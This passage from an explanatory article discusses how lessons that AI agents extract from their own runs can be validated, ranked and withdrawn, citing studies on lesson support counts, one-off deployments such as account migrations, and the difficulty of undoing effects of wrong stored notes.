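A third safeguard is to count how many separate runs led to the same lesson. Jayaram and colleagues merged 290 lessons into 191 and recorded how many originals were behind each one. They expected well-supported lessons to be safe, but one of these was to keep requesting pages of results until a page had fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20 when the default was 5, so it took a page of five items to be the last and missed the rest. The researchers concluded that "Support is recurrence,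 not correctness", since runs by the same model can repeat the same misunderstanding.

Coming from few runs is also a poor reason to discard a lesson. Of the 191 lessons, 144 came from a single run. The full set raised DeepSeek's score by 9.5 points, while a version compressed into 12 rules raised it by 2.9.

### When the deployment happens only once

A company that uses an agent to move its customer accounts to a new system will do so only once. The voting system normally has two models each perform a task twice and compares the results, which the company's developers can't do with the real move. They could do it in a test copy of the old system, but the lessons would apply only as far as the copy matches the original. Reviewers could also vote on the record of the real move. That would probably catch lessons that break a stated rule, but reviewers couldn't compare attempts, which is how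 many guesses about causes are exposed.

Counting the events that support each lesson doesn't help to rank the lessons, since each has only one. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores each stored procedure by the share of its later uses that succeeded. That score doesn't help either, because the lessons have no later uses yet. Even with later uses, the score would be hard to interpret, because a useless procedure would score about 90% on tasks that succeed 90% of the time anyway.

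Without waiting for a second run, the company can link lessons to evidence, require each lesson to cite a failure that really occurred, and allow the answer "change nothing" in its instructions for writing lessons. It can also check a lesson against outside evidence after one run, if such evidence exists. For example, it might compare the agent's claim that the old database was down with the database's own log. This could establish whether the failure happened as described, but the company would still have to judge whether it is likely to recur.

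Some of the risk remains whatever the company does, so it has to be able to withdraw a lesson. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. They found much more research on storing and retrieving that information than on correcting or removing it, and they describe undoing its effects as the rarest capability. A wrong note is easy to delete, but the later notes that an agent wrote while relying on it are much harder to find unless each one records what the agent had read.
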